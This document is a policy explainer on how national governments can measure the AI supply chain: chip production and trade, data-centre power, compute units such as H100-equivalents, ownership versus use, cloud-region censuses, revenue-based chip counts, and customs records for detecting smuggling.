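# Tracking the AI supply chain: how national governments can measure compute, data and model releases

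## The AI supply chain and why governments want to track it

The AI supply chain is the series of inputs and steps from making computer chips to putting an AI model into use. Companies design and manufacture specialised chips, install thousands of them in data centres, rent out the computing power, train models on large collections of data, and then sell access to the models or publish them for anyone to download. Private firms in several countries do nearly all of this work, and they disclose it unevenly. A government that wants to know how much AI its country can build, or who may soon build something dangerous, has to combine information from customs records, building permits, company accounts and what the firms choose to disclose.

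### From a chip to a model in use

GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, is several generations old, but outsiders know enough about its path through the AI supply chain to use it as an example. The path starts with AI chips, which are processors built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the AI policy institute IAPS.

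Nvidia designs chips, and other companies manufacture them. Engineers at a chip designer write an abstract description of the circuit and use software to turn it into a physical layout, which takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip. A fabrication plant then prints the layout in layers onto silicon wafers, in hundreds of steps. Usually a different facility cuts up the wafers, tests the pieces and packages the good ones. Packaging once meant adding little more than a protective cover with connectors, but for an AI chip it also means joining the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a specialised fast memory. The packaged chips are then mounted on boards, which are built into servers and racks.

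Very few firms can do the difficult steps in making AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the non-profit research group Epoch AI. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the memory. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on chips.

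The finished servers go into a data centre. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite a large Microsoft site in Iowa as the type that trained GPT-4, and think it could probably draw more than 100 megawatts (MW). A site's IT power is what its computing equipment can draw, including the servers and the network between them. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power, so a PUE of 1.2 means cooling, lighting and losses add another 20%. Operators usually quote PUE as an average over time, but Epoch AI sizes sites using peak PUE, the ratio of the facility's total power capacity to its IT capacity. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

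A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 10.2 kW, so the servers in a cluster of 20,000 H100s need 25.5 MW. Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment outside the servers, which brings IT power to about 29 MW. At a peak PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) of 1.2, the facility needs 35 MW.

Compute is the computing power itself, and its two units are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and researchers state the size of a training run in FLOP. FLOP/s is a speed: the number of these operations that a chip performs each second. Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed:

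H100e = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The number of H100 equivalents (H100e) is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a format that major developers now use widely, divided by the H100's peak speed. For the H100, Epoch AI uses half the speed on Nvidia's data sheet, because the listed figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity that most work cannot use. A Google TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. These figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. At its theoretical peak, the 20,000-chip cluster would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but a real training run would get only part of that.

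AI developers normally rent chips from a cloud provider, which keeps the hardware and sells access to it over the network. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's hardware as a cloud customer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its ownership figures do not show who uses the chips, because most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use. Who rents how much of a given site is often secret.

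Training is the computation that produces a model from data. The developer runs vast amounts of text, images or other material, much of it from the internet, through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference takes up most AI compute because users ask so many questions.

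The next stage is release. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights and sold access to the model through a programming interface, which let Duolingo and Khan Academy build products on it without having a copy. If OpenAI had published the weights, GPT-4 would have been an open-weight model. Anyone can copy such a model and run it on their own machines, and the copies can't be recalled.

### Measurement and monitoring

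The case for governments to track all this systematically predates GPT-4. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that governments build the capacity themselves. They would set the aims and keep the core datasets even where outside researchers did some of the work. The paper distinguishes measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is continuing to measure it over time. A count of the AI chips in a country is a measurement, and a consultant could deliver one. Monitoring needs the same definitions every quarter, long-term staff and sources that remain available. Counts go out of date quickly in this field. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according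 to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a two-year-old sales figure is too low by a factor of about six.

The 2021 proposal addresses the supply chain in one of its eight suggested pilot projects, which would monitor what share of the key inputs to AI different actors control. Most of the proposal concerns other matters, such as bias in deployed systems and progress on research benchmarks. The inputs Whittlestone and Clark name are talent, data, computational resources, and the means to produce them, so the project would cover chip factories as well as chips. Its purpose was to learn whom a government would need to regulate and where it could intervene. Rough figures now exist for whole countries. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

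The proposal limits what governments could learn about individual companies. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark explain that governments would analyse what is commercially available and would not seek "privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer could expect, though they allow for confidential exchanges with industry on security matters. This rule is sensible for testing a face-recognition product, which a government can buy like anyone else, but it suits the pilot on key inputs badly. OpenAI's customers don't learn how many chips it rents, and without such figures governments can only estimate each developer's share of compute from the outside.

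The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), written for the UK, adopts both definitions and drops the limit. The institute argues that a government, unlike private researchers, can obtain commercially sensitive information, either as a trusted intermediary or, if necessary, by statute. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published shortly before, had left out such information, including the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. The figure of 25,000 chips therefore rests on outside reports.

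The institute wanted the UK to start small pilots immediately, two of which concern the supply chain. In one, the government would regularly collect, and perhaps publish, data on compute use and expected compute needs for training and inference. The data would come from financial reports, import duties, export controls, and voluntary disclosures by companies and researchers. In the other, the government would ask organisations to tell it when they planned a large training run, though they would have no legal duty to do so. This request would build on a promise by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give the UK early or priority access to their models. The institute admitted that nobody yet knew how much warning a government would need or what it could do in response.

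Both proposals also warn governments against depending on third parties for the data, but governments already do. When staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) charted the growth of AI computing clusters, they used Epoch AI's figures and had to treat those for China as lower bounds. The coverage of such data (the share of what exists that it captures) is improving from a low base. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its newer data-centre database covers 46% of global AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

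### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for starting with compute. They rate the inputs to AI on four properties:

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | high | high | high | high |
| Data | low | medium | medium | low |
| Algorithms | low | low | medium | medium |
| Talent | medium | medium | low | medium |

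These ratings are judgements, but the reasons for them are concrete. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips, tens of megawatts and buildings the size of several football fields, with cooling and power equipment to match. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 MW in 2023. Datasets and algorithms are harder to detect because they are just files.

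Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same time. Published data and algorithms are harder to restrict because they cost almost nothing to copy. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Excludability matters more for controlling AI than for tracking it, but it also helps with tracking, since a cloud provider that can refuse customers is in a position to know who they are.

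Compute can be measured by counting chips and looking up their specifications. Talent has no comparable unit; citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary by field. The supply chain is also concentrated, so a government has few firms to ask for information. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at over 90%. Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of AI computing capacity at over 66% in late 2025, but that total includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the difference between the two figures does not measure a fall in Nvidia's share.

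Finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it, and most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware. Governments can learn how the chips are used only if operators report it, which raises privacy problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute also expected that compute might become a poorer guide to capability as developers found ways to get more from less compute or turned to specialised models. Compute is the easiest input to track, but a government that tracks nothing else will learn how much computing takes place and little about what it is used for.

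### Decisions that depend on the figures

Electricity planners have to decide how much generation and transmission to build for data centres that will open in two or three years. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power, compared with a peak demand of 11 GW for New York City. A planner who counted only IT power would underestimate the total by nearly a quarter. Planners can estimate fuel needs from average consumption, which is typically 60–80% of capacity, but transmission lines have to be able to carry peak demand.

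Governments use industrial policy to subsidise parts of the supply chain, and they have to decide which ones. The US and EU CHIPS Acts each put about $50 billion into semiconductor manufacturing, according to Sastry and colleagues. If the aim is more AI chips, another fabrication plant helps little while another input is scarce, and in late 2025 the tightest constraint was perhaps high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI publishes separate estimates for memory, advanced wafers and packaging, which is the breakdown a ministry would need. A government more worried about disruption than volume would look at its exposure to supply shocks instead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

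Export controls raise the question of whether Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to China. IFP, an advocacy think tank, argues that the United States loses more computing power than China gains from every H200 exported, because the H200 takes up manufacturing capacity that could produce newer chips for American buyers. This argument holds only while that capacity is short, so testing it requires production figures. To enforce the controls, governments also need figures on smuggling, which are poor. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly 3% of the world's stock. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. The high estimate is more than five times the low one, which makes it hard to judge whether the controls work.

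Tracking compute can give governments early warning of powerful AI systems, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Whittlestone and Clark therefore expected that monitoring where large amounts of compute are in use would show who was likely to build powerful systems next. This would help governments decide whose unreleased models to test, and when. According to Sastry and colleagues, before the autumn of 2023 the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when the public did, which is too late for testing before release. Legal duties that apply above a compute threshold are one remedy. Few companies are candidates for this testing; Epoch AI (2026) believes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had the most compute available in 2025–2026. However, their total capacity does not reveal a training run, because much of it serves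 customers. A narrow model with dangerous abilities, in biology for instance, may also need so little compute that monitoring large clusters would miss it.

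## Choosing what to measure

An indicator is a figure that a government collects regularly because a decision depends on it, so the government should identify the decision first. For example, a science ministry that wants to know whether its country has enough AI compute must first settle who needs the compute and what for. If it is deciding whether to buy a cluster for universities, it needs to know how many chip-hours academic groups can get now, what they pay and how long they wait. The number of AI chips in the country would help very little, because it could double when a foreign cloud company opened a site for foreign customers, leaving the universities no better off. The ministry should also work out beforehand which values would lead it to buy the cluster. If no value would change its decision, it doesn't need to ask respondents for the data.

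The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in 2023 that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it (*A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*). Its later paper, *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, maps the physical part of the supply chain, from chip design to cloud services, but leaves out data and models. The table below covers the physical part as well as data and models, with one row per link in the chain.

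| Link | Quantity | Unit | How often | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Output of AI chips, and of the memory, wafers and packaging they need | Chips by model, H100e; wafers | Quarterly | Which step to subsidise |
| Chip trade | AI chips entering and leaving the country | Chips by model, H100e | Monthly | How to set and enforce export controls |
| Data centres | Power capacity: operating, under construction, announced | MW of IT power and of facility power | Twice a year | Where to build generation and transmission |
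| Rented compute | Capacity that each large customer rents, and the share in use | H100e; chip-hours | Quarterly | Whether to fund public compute; which developers to watch |
| Training data | Sources and size of each major dataset | Tokens (fragments of words), images, hours of video | Once per model | Whether to investigate copyright or privacy breaches |
| Training | Computation of each large run | FLOP | Before the run and at its end | Which unreleased models to test |
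| Release | New models and versions, with or without open weights | Models | Weekly | Which released models to test |
| Inference | Work done for users | Tokens; chip-hours | Quarterly | How much capacity the economy will need |

The frequencies are judgements, based on how fast each quantity changes and how long the decision can wait. A grid planner working two or three years ahead can use figures that are six months old. A training run may take only 90 days, so a government relying on a quarterly survey could first learn of it after it had ended.

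### Stock or flow, capacity or use

Governments can measure compute as a stock, the amount in place on a given date, or as a flow, the amount added over a period. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100e, tripled during 2025, and that buyers installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024. If so, about two thirds of the stock at the end of the year was less than twelve months old. An export ban can cut a country's flow to almost nothing within weeks, while the chips already there keep running for years. A government therefore needs the flow to check whether the ban is being obeyed and the stock to judge what the country can still train.

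Adding up past sales and subtracting the chips that owners have retired gives a rough estimate of the stock. This overstates the number in use, because Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, and some then wait for a building or a power connection. Announced projects need even more care. Federal Reserve staff charted planned AI clusters separately from existing ones, included planned clusters with no opening date in the 2030 total, and left out China's plans because they knew too little about them. These choices are reasonable for a chart, but a planner who read the 2030 total as a forecast would be assuming that the undated projects will be built by then.

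Governments can measure capacity, which is how much computing the chips could do, or use, which is how much they are doing. This difference underlies a dispute in Europe over public money. The European Commission wants to expand compute with AI gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres. The think tank interface objects that the plan treats a shortage of compute as the main thing holding Europe back and neglects demand. Occupancy figures would help settle this. The Commission has a good case if customers already fill Europe's existing clusters, but if many chips sit idle, a lack of customers is the bigger problem. For early warning of powerful models, though, capacity is the safer measure, because a developer could put idle chips to work at short notice.

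### Location, ownership and use

Chips can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third. In a hypothetical example, a data centre in country A holds 20,000 H100s, and a cloud company from country B owns them and rents them all to a laboratory in country C. Apart from this site, A has 10,000 H100e, B has 50,000 and C has 5,000, and local firms in each country own and use them.

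| Country | By location | By ownership | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 50,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| C | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

Each column adds up to the 85,000 H100e that exist. But if each government uses the rule that gives it the highest count, A reports 30,000, B reports 70,000 and C reports 25,000. The total is then 125,000, which is 40,000 more than exist.

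All three rules are valid. A needs the figure by location because its grid operator has to supply about 35 MW to the site whoever owns the chips, and its inspectors can enter the building. But A's researchers can't use any of the 20,000 chips. B's government needs the figure by owner because it can order its company to identify a customer or drop it. C's government needs the figure by use to know what its laboratory could train, though four fifths of C's total disappears if the lease ends. The simplest remedy is to record the site once, with separate fields for the countries of the building, the owner and the tenant, and to print the rule beside every total.

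The claims in the example have a legal basis. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to comply with data requests wherever the data is stored. Whether a claim gives the state real control depends on enforcement and on how far the company cooperates.

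Richardson and colleagues listed 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operate 18% of the projects by number and 48% by investment value, which the researchers use as a rough proxy for size. They could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, so a government that builds such a register from public sources should expect many blank entries. An operator may also run a site without owning its chips, in which case the record needs a fourth field for the chips' owner.

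A government can pay for a site and still depend on foreign firms to run it. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, for example, has a government sponsor and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, but the American company Oracle provides the cloud service. The project is one of 185 in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Washington think tank CNAS. More than three fifths of the index's infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve a US company.

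Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of who owns AI chips and how much compute leading developers use. It began publishing the usage estimates with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its estimate of chips smuggled into China includes only chips that smugglers physically moved there, and excludes those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

### Where the H100-equivalent misleads

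The South Korean language model A.X K1 gives an idea of how far a real training run can fall short of the peak speed on which the H100e is based. According to CNAS, SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on H200 chips, starting with 1,024 and ending with 1,536, and used 8-bit numbers. The training text came to roughly 10 trillion tokens, and the model uses 33 billion of its 519 billion weights for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight in use:

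6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At peak speed, the chips would have performed between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so the run achieved about 10–15% of the peak. This estimate is rough because it assumes a single pass through the text and ignores some of the arithmetic. An official who multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed would have estimated seven to ten times the compute the run likely used, which matters if a legal duty starts at a compute threshold. The share of peak speed achieved varies from run to run, so officials cannot correct for it with a fixed factor.

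For inference, a chip's peak processing speed can be nearly irrelevant. To write each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference table for engineers, puts the H100's memory speed at about 3.35 terabytes per second and the H200's at about 4.8, so an H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights and an H200 needs 15. The arithmetic, at about two operations per weight, would take either chip 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out that the two chips have the same processing performance, so each counts as one H100e, yet the H200 can answer a single user over 40% faster. Operators usually serve many users at once, so the chip can read the weights once for all of them. But each conversation also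 takes up memory, and the H200 has room for more of them, with 141 GB to the H100's 80.

Large models do not fit on one chip, so the chips also have to pass results to each other for every token, and the delays add up. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) identifies memory and these delays as the main bottlenecks of inference, and predicts that long inputs and reasoning models will make them worse. Two clusters with the same H100e can therefore serve quite different numbers of users.

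In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A government that tracked only H100e would have seriously underestimated how fast the supply of agents could grow. A government could also measure speed directly. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark that runs models on different chips and includes a long coding task of the kind agents do. Its results are closer to real work than a chip's data sheet, but they also depend on the software and the model, so a rise from one year to the next does not necessarily mean that chips have improved.

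Even peak speed depends on the number format. Epoch AI finds that its choice of 8-bit numbers rarely matters, because most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, but it can matter for newer chips that also handle 4-bit numbers. IFP forecasts a US lead over China in compute of 1.2 to 6.7 times if H200 exports were unrestricted, depending partly on how widely developers adopt a 4-bit format. The H100e is good enough for a headline figure, but a statistical office should also keep the underlying counts by chip model so that it can recalculate the whole series when a better unit becomes available.

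### How countries compare so far

The best-known comparisons count places where customers can rent AI chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins from the Oxford Internet Institute and its partners, covers six large American and Chinese cloud providers. It uses the providers' websites and customer interfaces to list every cloud region (a group of connected data centres in one area) and records which of five Nvidia chips each region offered in October 2023. Of the 187 regions it found in 39 countries, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips.

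The researchers divided countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training, the "Compute South" has older chips better suited to inference, and "Compute Deserts" have no public cloud AI compute. Seventeen countries (counting Hong Kong separately) offered the A100 or the newer H100, and thirteen had only the V100 from 2017. Most countries were Compute Deserts. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight of them in the United States.

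The main weakness of this method is that it counts a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with tens of thousands. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, but these counts are a poor measure of the two countries' computing power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts, three of them at large cloud providers, for chip quantities, but none was willing or able to give a figure. The researchers also left out custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, and private clusters, such as those Meta used to train its Llama models.

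A second census, from 2025, added three European providers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the Oxford team found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The EU had 27 of the 132 regions, the United States 26 and China 22, but US companies operated 87, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. In South America, only Brazil had AI chips for rent, although Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s in 2023. A drop like this can mean that a provider withdrew the chips or that researchers stopped counting an old model, so a government that repeats the census should keep the old chip list alongside the new one.

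The OECD's figures are not an independent check on Oxford's. The pilot in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* covers the same 187 regions, six providers and 39 economies. Lehdonvirta is also the lead author of the OECD working paper on the method, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. In the pilot, 13 OECD members hosted compute suited to training, four more had compute suited only to running models, and the rest had none.

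The OECD has since automated the count. Its software queries seven providers' public interfaces and sorts availability zones, which are subdivisions of regions, into four tiers by their best chip. This is cheap, and any government could repeat it with an ordinary customer account. The results go out of date quickly, though. Six large providers opened 15 new regions in 2025, up from eight in 2024 (S&P Global, 2026). The tiers are also coarse, since a zone with a single A100 ranks as high as one full of B300s, which are several years newer. The count does not yet include Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave.

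The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, measures how much compute countries have as well as whether they have any, but much of what it counts is not AI compute. It defines compute broadly, as the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale, and combines several sources. In June 2025, high-income countries had 97% of the computing capacity in the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers. They also had 77% of the power capacity of co-location data centres, which rent space to other companies' servers. Low-income countries, with 9% of the world's population, had less than 0.1% of co-location capacity.

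Most scientific supercomputers were not designed to train AI models, and co-location figures leave out the data centres that companies such as Google and Meta build for themselves. Entry to the TOP500 list of supercomputers is voluntary, and the World Bank thinks its figure for China's capacity is probably too low. It calls its findings "just indicative" and blames the poor data on company secrecy, national security and the lack of common reporting standards.

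The World Bank also tries to measure access to compute, since a country without data centres can rent it abroad. It estimates that high-income countries bought 84% of US cloud exports in 2023 and low-income countries practically none. But recorded US exports came to only $8.3 billion, or 4% of the three largest providers' revenue, so trade statistics probably miss most of what those providers sell to foreign customers.

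How far ahead the United States appears to be depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 computing capacity, June 2025 (World Bank) | about 50% | 2% |
| Co-location power capacity, June 2025 (World Bank) | nearly 40% | 7% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, 2025 (ITPro) | 20% | 17% |
| AI compute since 2022, by where it ended up (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% |

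Only Epoch AI's estimate weights AI chips by their computing power, which makes it the closest of the four to a measure of the national stock of AI compute. It counts chips by location, so it includes chips in the United States that foreign laboratories rent and leaves out those that American companies run abroad.

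## Counting AI chips

Chip makers publish their revenue every quarter but seldom say how many AI chips they sold, so most public counts start from revenue. Customs records, export licences and smuggling investigations each add information missing from company accounts, mostly about where the chips went.

### From revenue to chips

The Epoch AI sales figures in the earlier sections come from a method that Josh You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, set out in detail. For AMD and Nvidia they take the revenue from AI chips, split it between the models on sale, and divide each part by that model's average price:

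chips of one model = AI chip revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ its average price

AMD, which competes with Nvidia, reported $2.83 billion of data-centre revenue for the second quarter of 2024. That figure includes ordinary server processors, so on its own it is of little use for counting AI chips. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that the MI300 family of AI chips had brought in more than $1 billion in the quarter. Press and analyst reports put the price of the main model, the MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000, with Microsoft paying close to $10,000. Revenue of $1 billion would mean about 67,000 chips at $15,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000.

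The estimate is complicated by a cheaper chip in the same family, the MI300A. AMD supplied about 44,500 of them to the American supercomputer El Capitan, mostly in the second and third quarters of 2024, for perhaps $6,000 to $7,500 each. If half arrived in the second quarter, they brought in roughly $150 million, and the range for the quarter rises to 79,000 to 107,000 chips.

To carry these uncertainties through to the result, You and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval around it. For example, if revenue is fixed at $1 billion and every price from $10,000 to $15,000 is equally likely, the median is 80,000 chips and the interval runs from about 68,000 to 98,000. The interval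 widens when revenue is also uncertain. AMD's AI chip revenue for the third quarter of 2025, for instance, is estimated at $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion, and AMD was then moving from a chip that sold for $10,000 to $20,000 to others that sold for $22,000 to $30,000.

The method can be checked against a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The revenue model gives $126 billion for the same chips, which implies 5 million chips at $25,000 each, a quarter too many, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Huang may have rounded his figures, and some of the revenue probably came from server parts and a lesser chip, the L40. Nvidia discloses more than any other vendor, so an error of up to a quarter in its case is a reasonable guide to how far to trust the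 method elsewhere.

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so You and colleagues start from Broadcom's revenue and subtract what other customers paid. They then estimate the price of a TPU from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin, which gives about $12,000 for the TPUv7. A semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money. For Amazon's Trainium2, You and colleagues start from two large data centres with about 1.3 million chips between them, and judge that these hold roughly half of the total.

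The dataset covers five chip suppliers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. A government that could require just the four American suppliers to report deliveries by chip model and country would need very little of this modelling.

### Who owns the chips

Nvidia has told investors that large cloud providers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half between companies. Analysts put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024, or roughly 21% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then checks these shares against what the companies invest. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI building boom. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Finally, Epoch AI converts shares of revenue into shares of chips, adjusting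 slightly because the largest buyers pay less per chip.

Epoch AI's other assignments are cruder. It assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google, all of Amazon's chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers. It puts whatever it cannot assign into "Other", a leftover category where mistakes can go unnoticed. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

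Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of that was running, according to Epoch AI, if chips take three months to go into service. In the latest ownership figures, which are for the same date, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, or 25% of the total, and Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, without allowing for smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

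The estimate for China depends heavily on whether one counts the computing power it owns or the computing power it uses. Five per cent of 20 million H100e is 1 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million) because it adds smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Four estimates of Huawei's output

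For Huawei, You and colleagues do not model revenue. They weigh up other people's estimates of how many Ascend chips, its main AI line, the company makes. Those for 2025 come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the broker Bernstein, the news agency Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department:

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
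| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | no figure | about 300,000 | no figure |
| US Commerce Department | no figure | no figure | 200,000 |

The highest total is four times the lowest. You et al. suspect that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had long relied on TSMC for processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) and on imported high-bandwidth memory, so a count of all-Chinese chips would leave out much of its output. If so, both figures could be right. Timing may also explain some of the gap, because SemiAnalysis's figure is a projection, and dies made in one year can reach customers in the next. The Commerce Department also administers the export controls, and a low figure makes them look effective.

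The mix of chip models matters as much as the total number of chips. At the midpoints of the published speeds, a 910C counts as about 0.78 H100e and a 910B as 0.34. SemiAnalysis's total is only 15% higher than Bernstein's in chips but over 40% higher in H100e, at about 560,000 against 390,000.

You and colleagues settled on about 800,000 chips, mainly because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail than anyone else. Their simulation estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. This range excludes Bernstein's figure and is far above the Commerce Department's, which would be at most about 160,000 H100e. A simulation can only reflect the ranges its makers accept as plausible, so a narrow interval may just mean they trusted one source. A statistical office with conflicting figures like these would do better to publish each one with its definition.

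### What customs records add

Customs records show where chips go, which is hard to learn from company accounts. They are published monthly, so Federal Reserve staff could chart AI-related imports month by month. They omit chips that stay in the country where they were made, so Epoch AI adds estimates of domestic production when it calculates national shares.

The main weakness of customs data is that no standard code in the Harmonized System, which customs authorities around the world use to classify goods, is specific to AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data website OEC, uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in. World imports under that code were $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in roughly the same year was $47.5 billion, so most of those imports must have been other things, such as laptop processors.

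Many AI chips cross borders inside finished servers, which have a different customs code. The declared value of a server also includes its memory, ordinary processors and other parts. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. An official who divided the value of $1 billion of these servers by $25,000 a chip would count 40,000 chips, when the servers held about 29,000.

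Re-exports can cause double counting, since a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to a third country can appear in both countries' imports. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. A rise was to be expected because Malaysia was becoming a data-centre hub, but the export figures do not measure how many of the servers stayed there.

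Comparing the trade records of exporting and importing countries can help detect chip smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Isabel Juniewicz, September 2026) reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this gap, because a smuggler has good reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but much less reason to hide the goods from Chinese officials, since selling these chips is legal in China. Honest trade can also produce gaps. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going, so servers sold through a third country may be recorded as trade between the two countries by only one of them.

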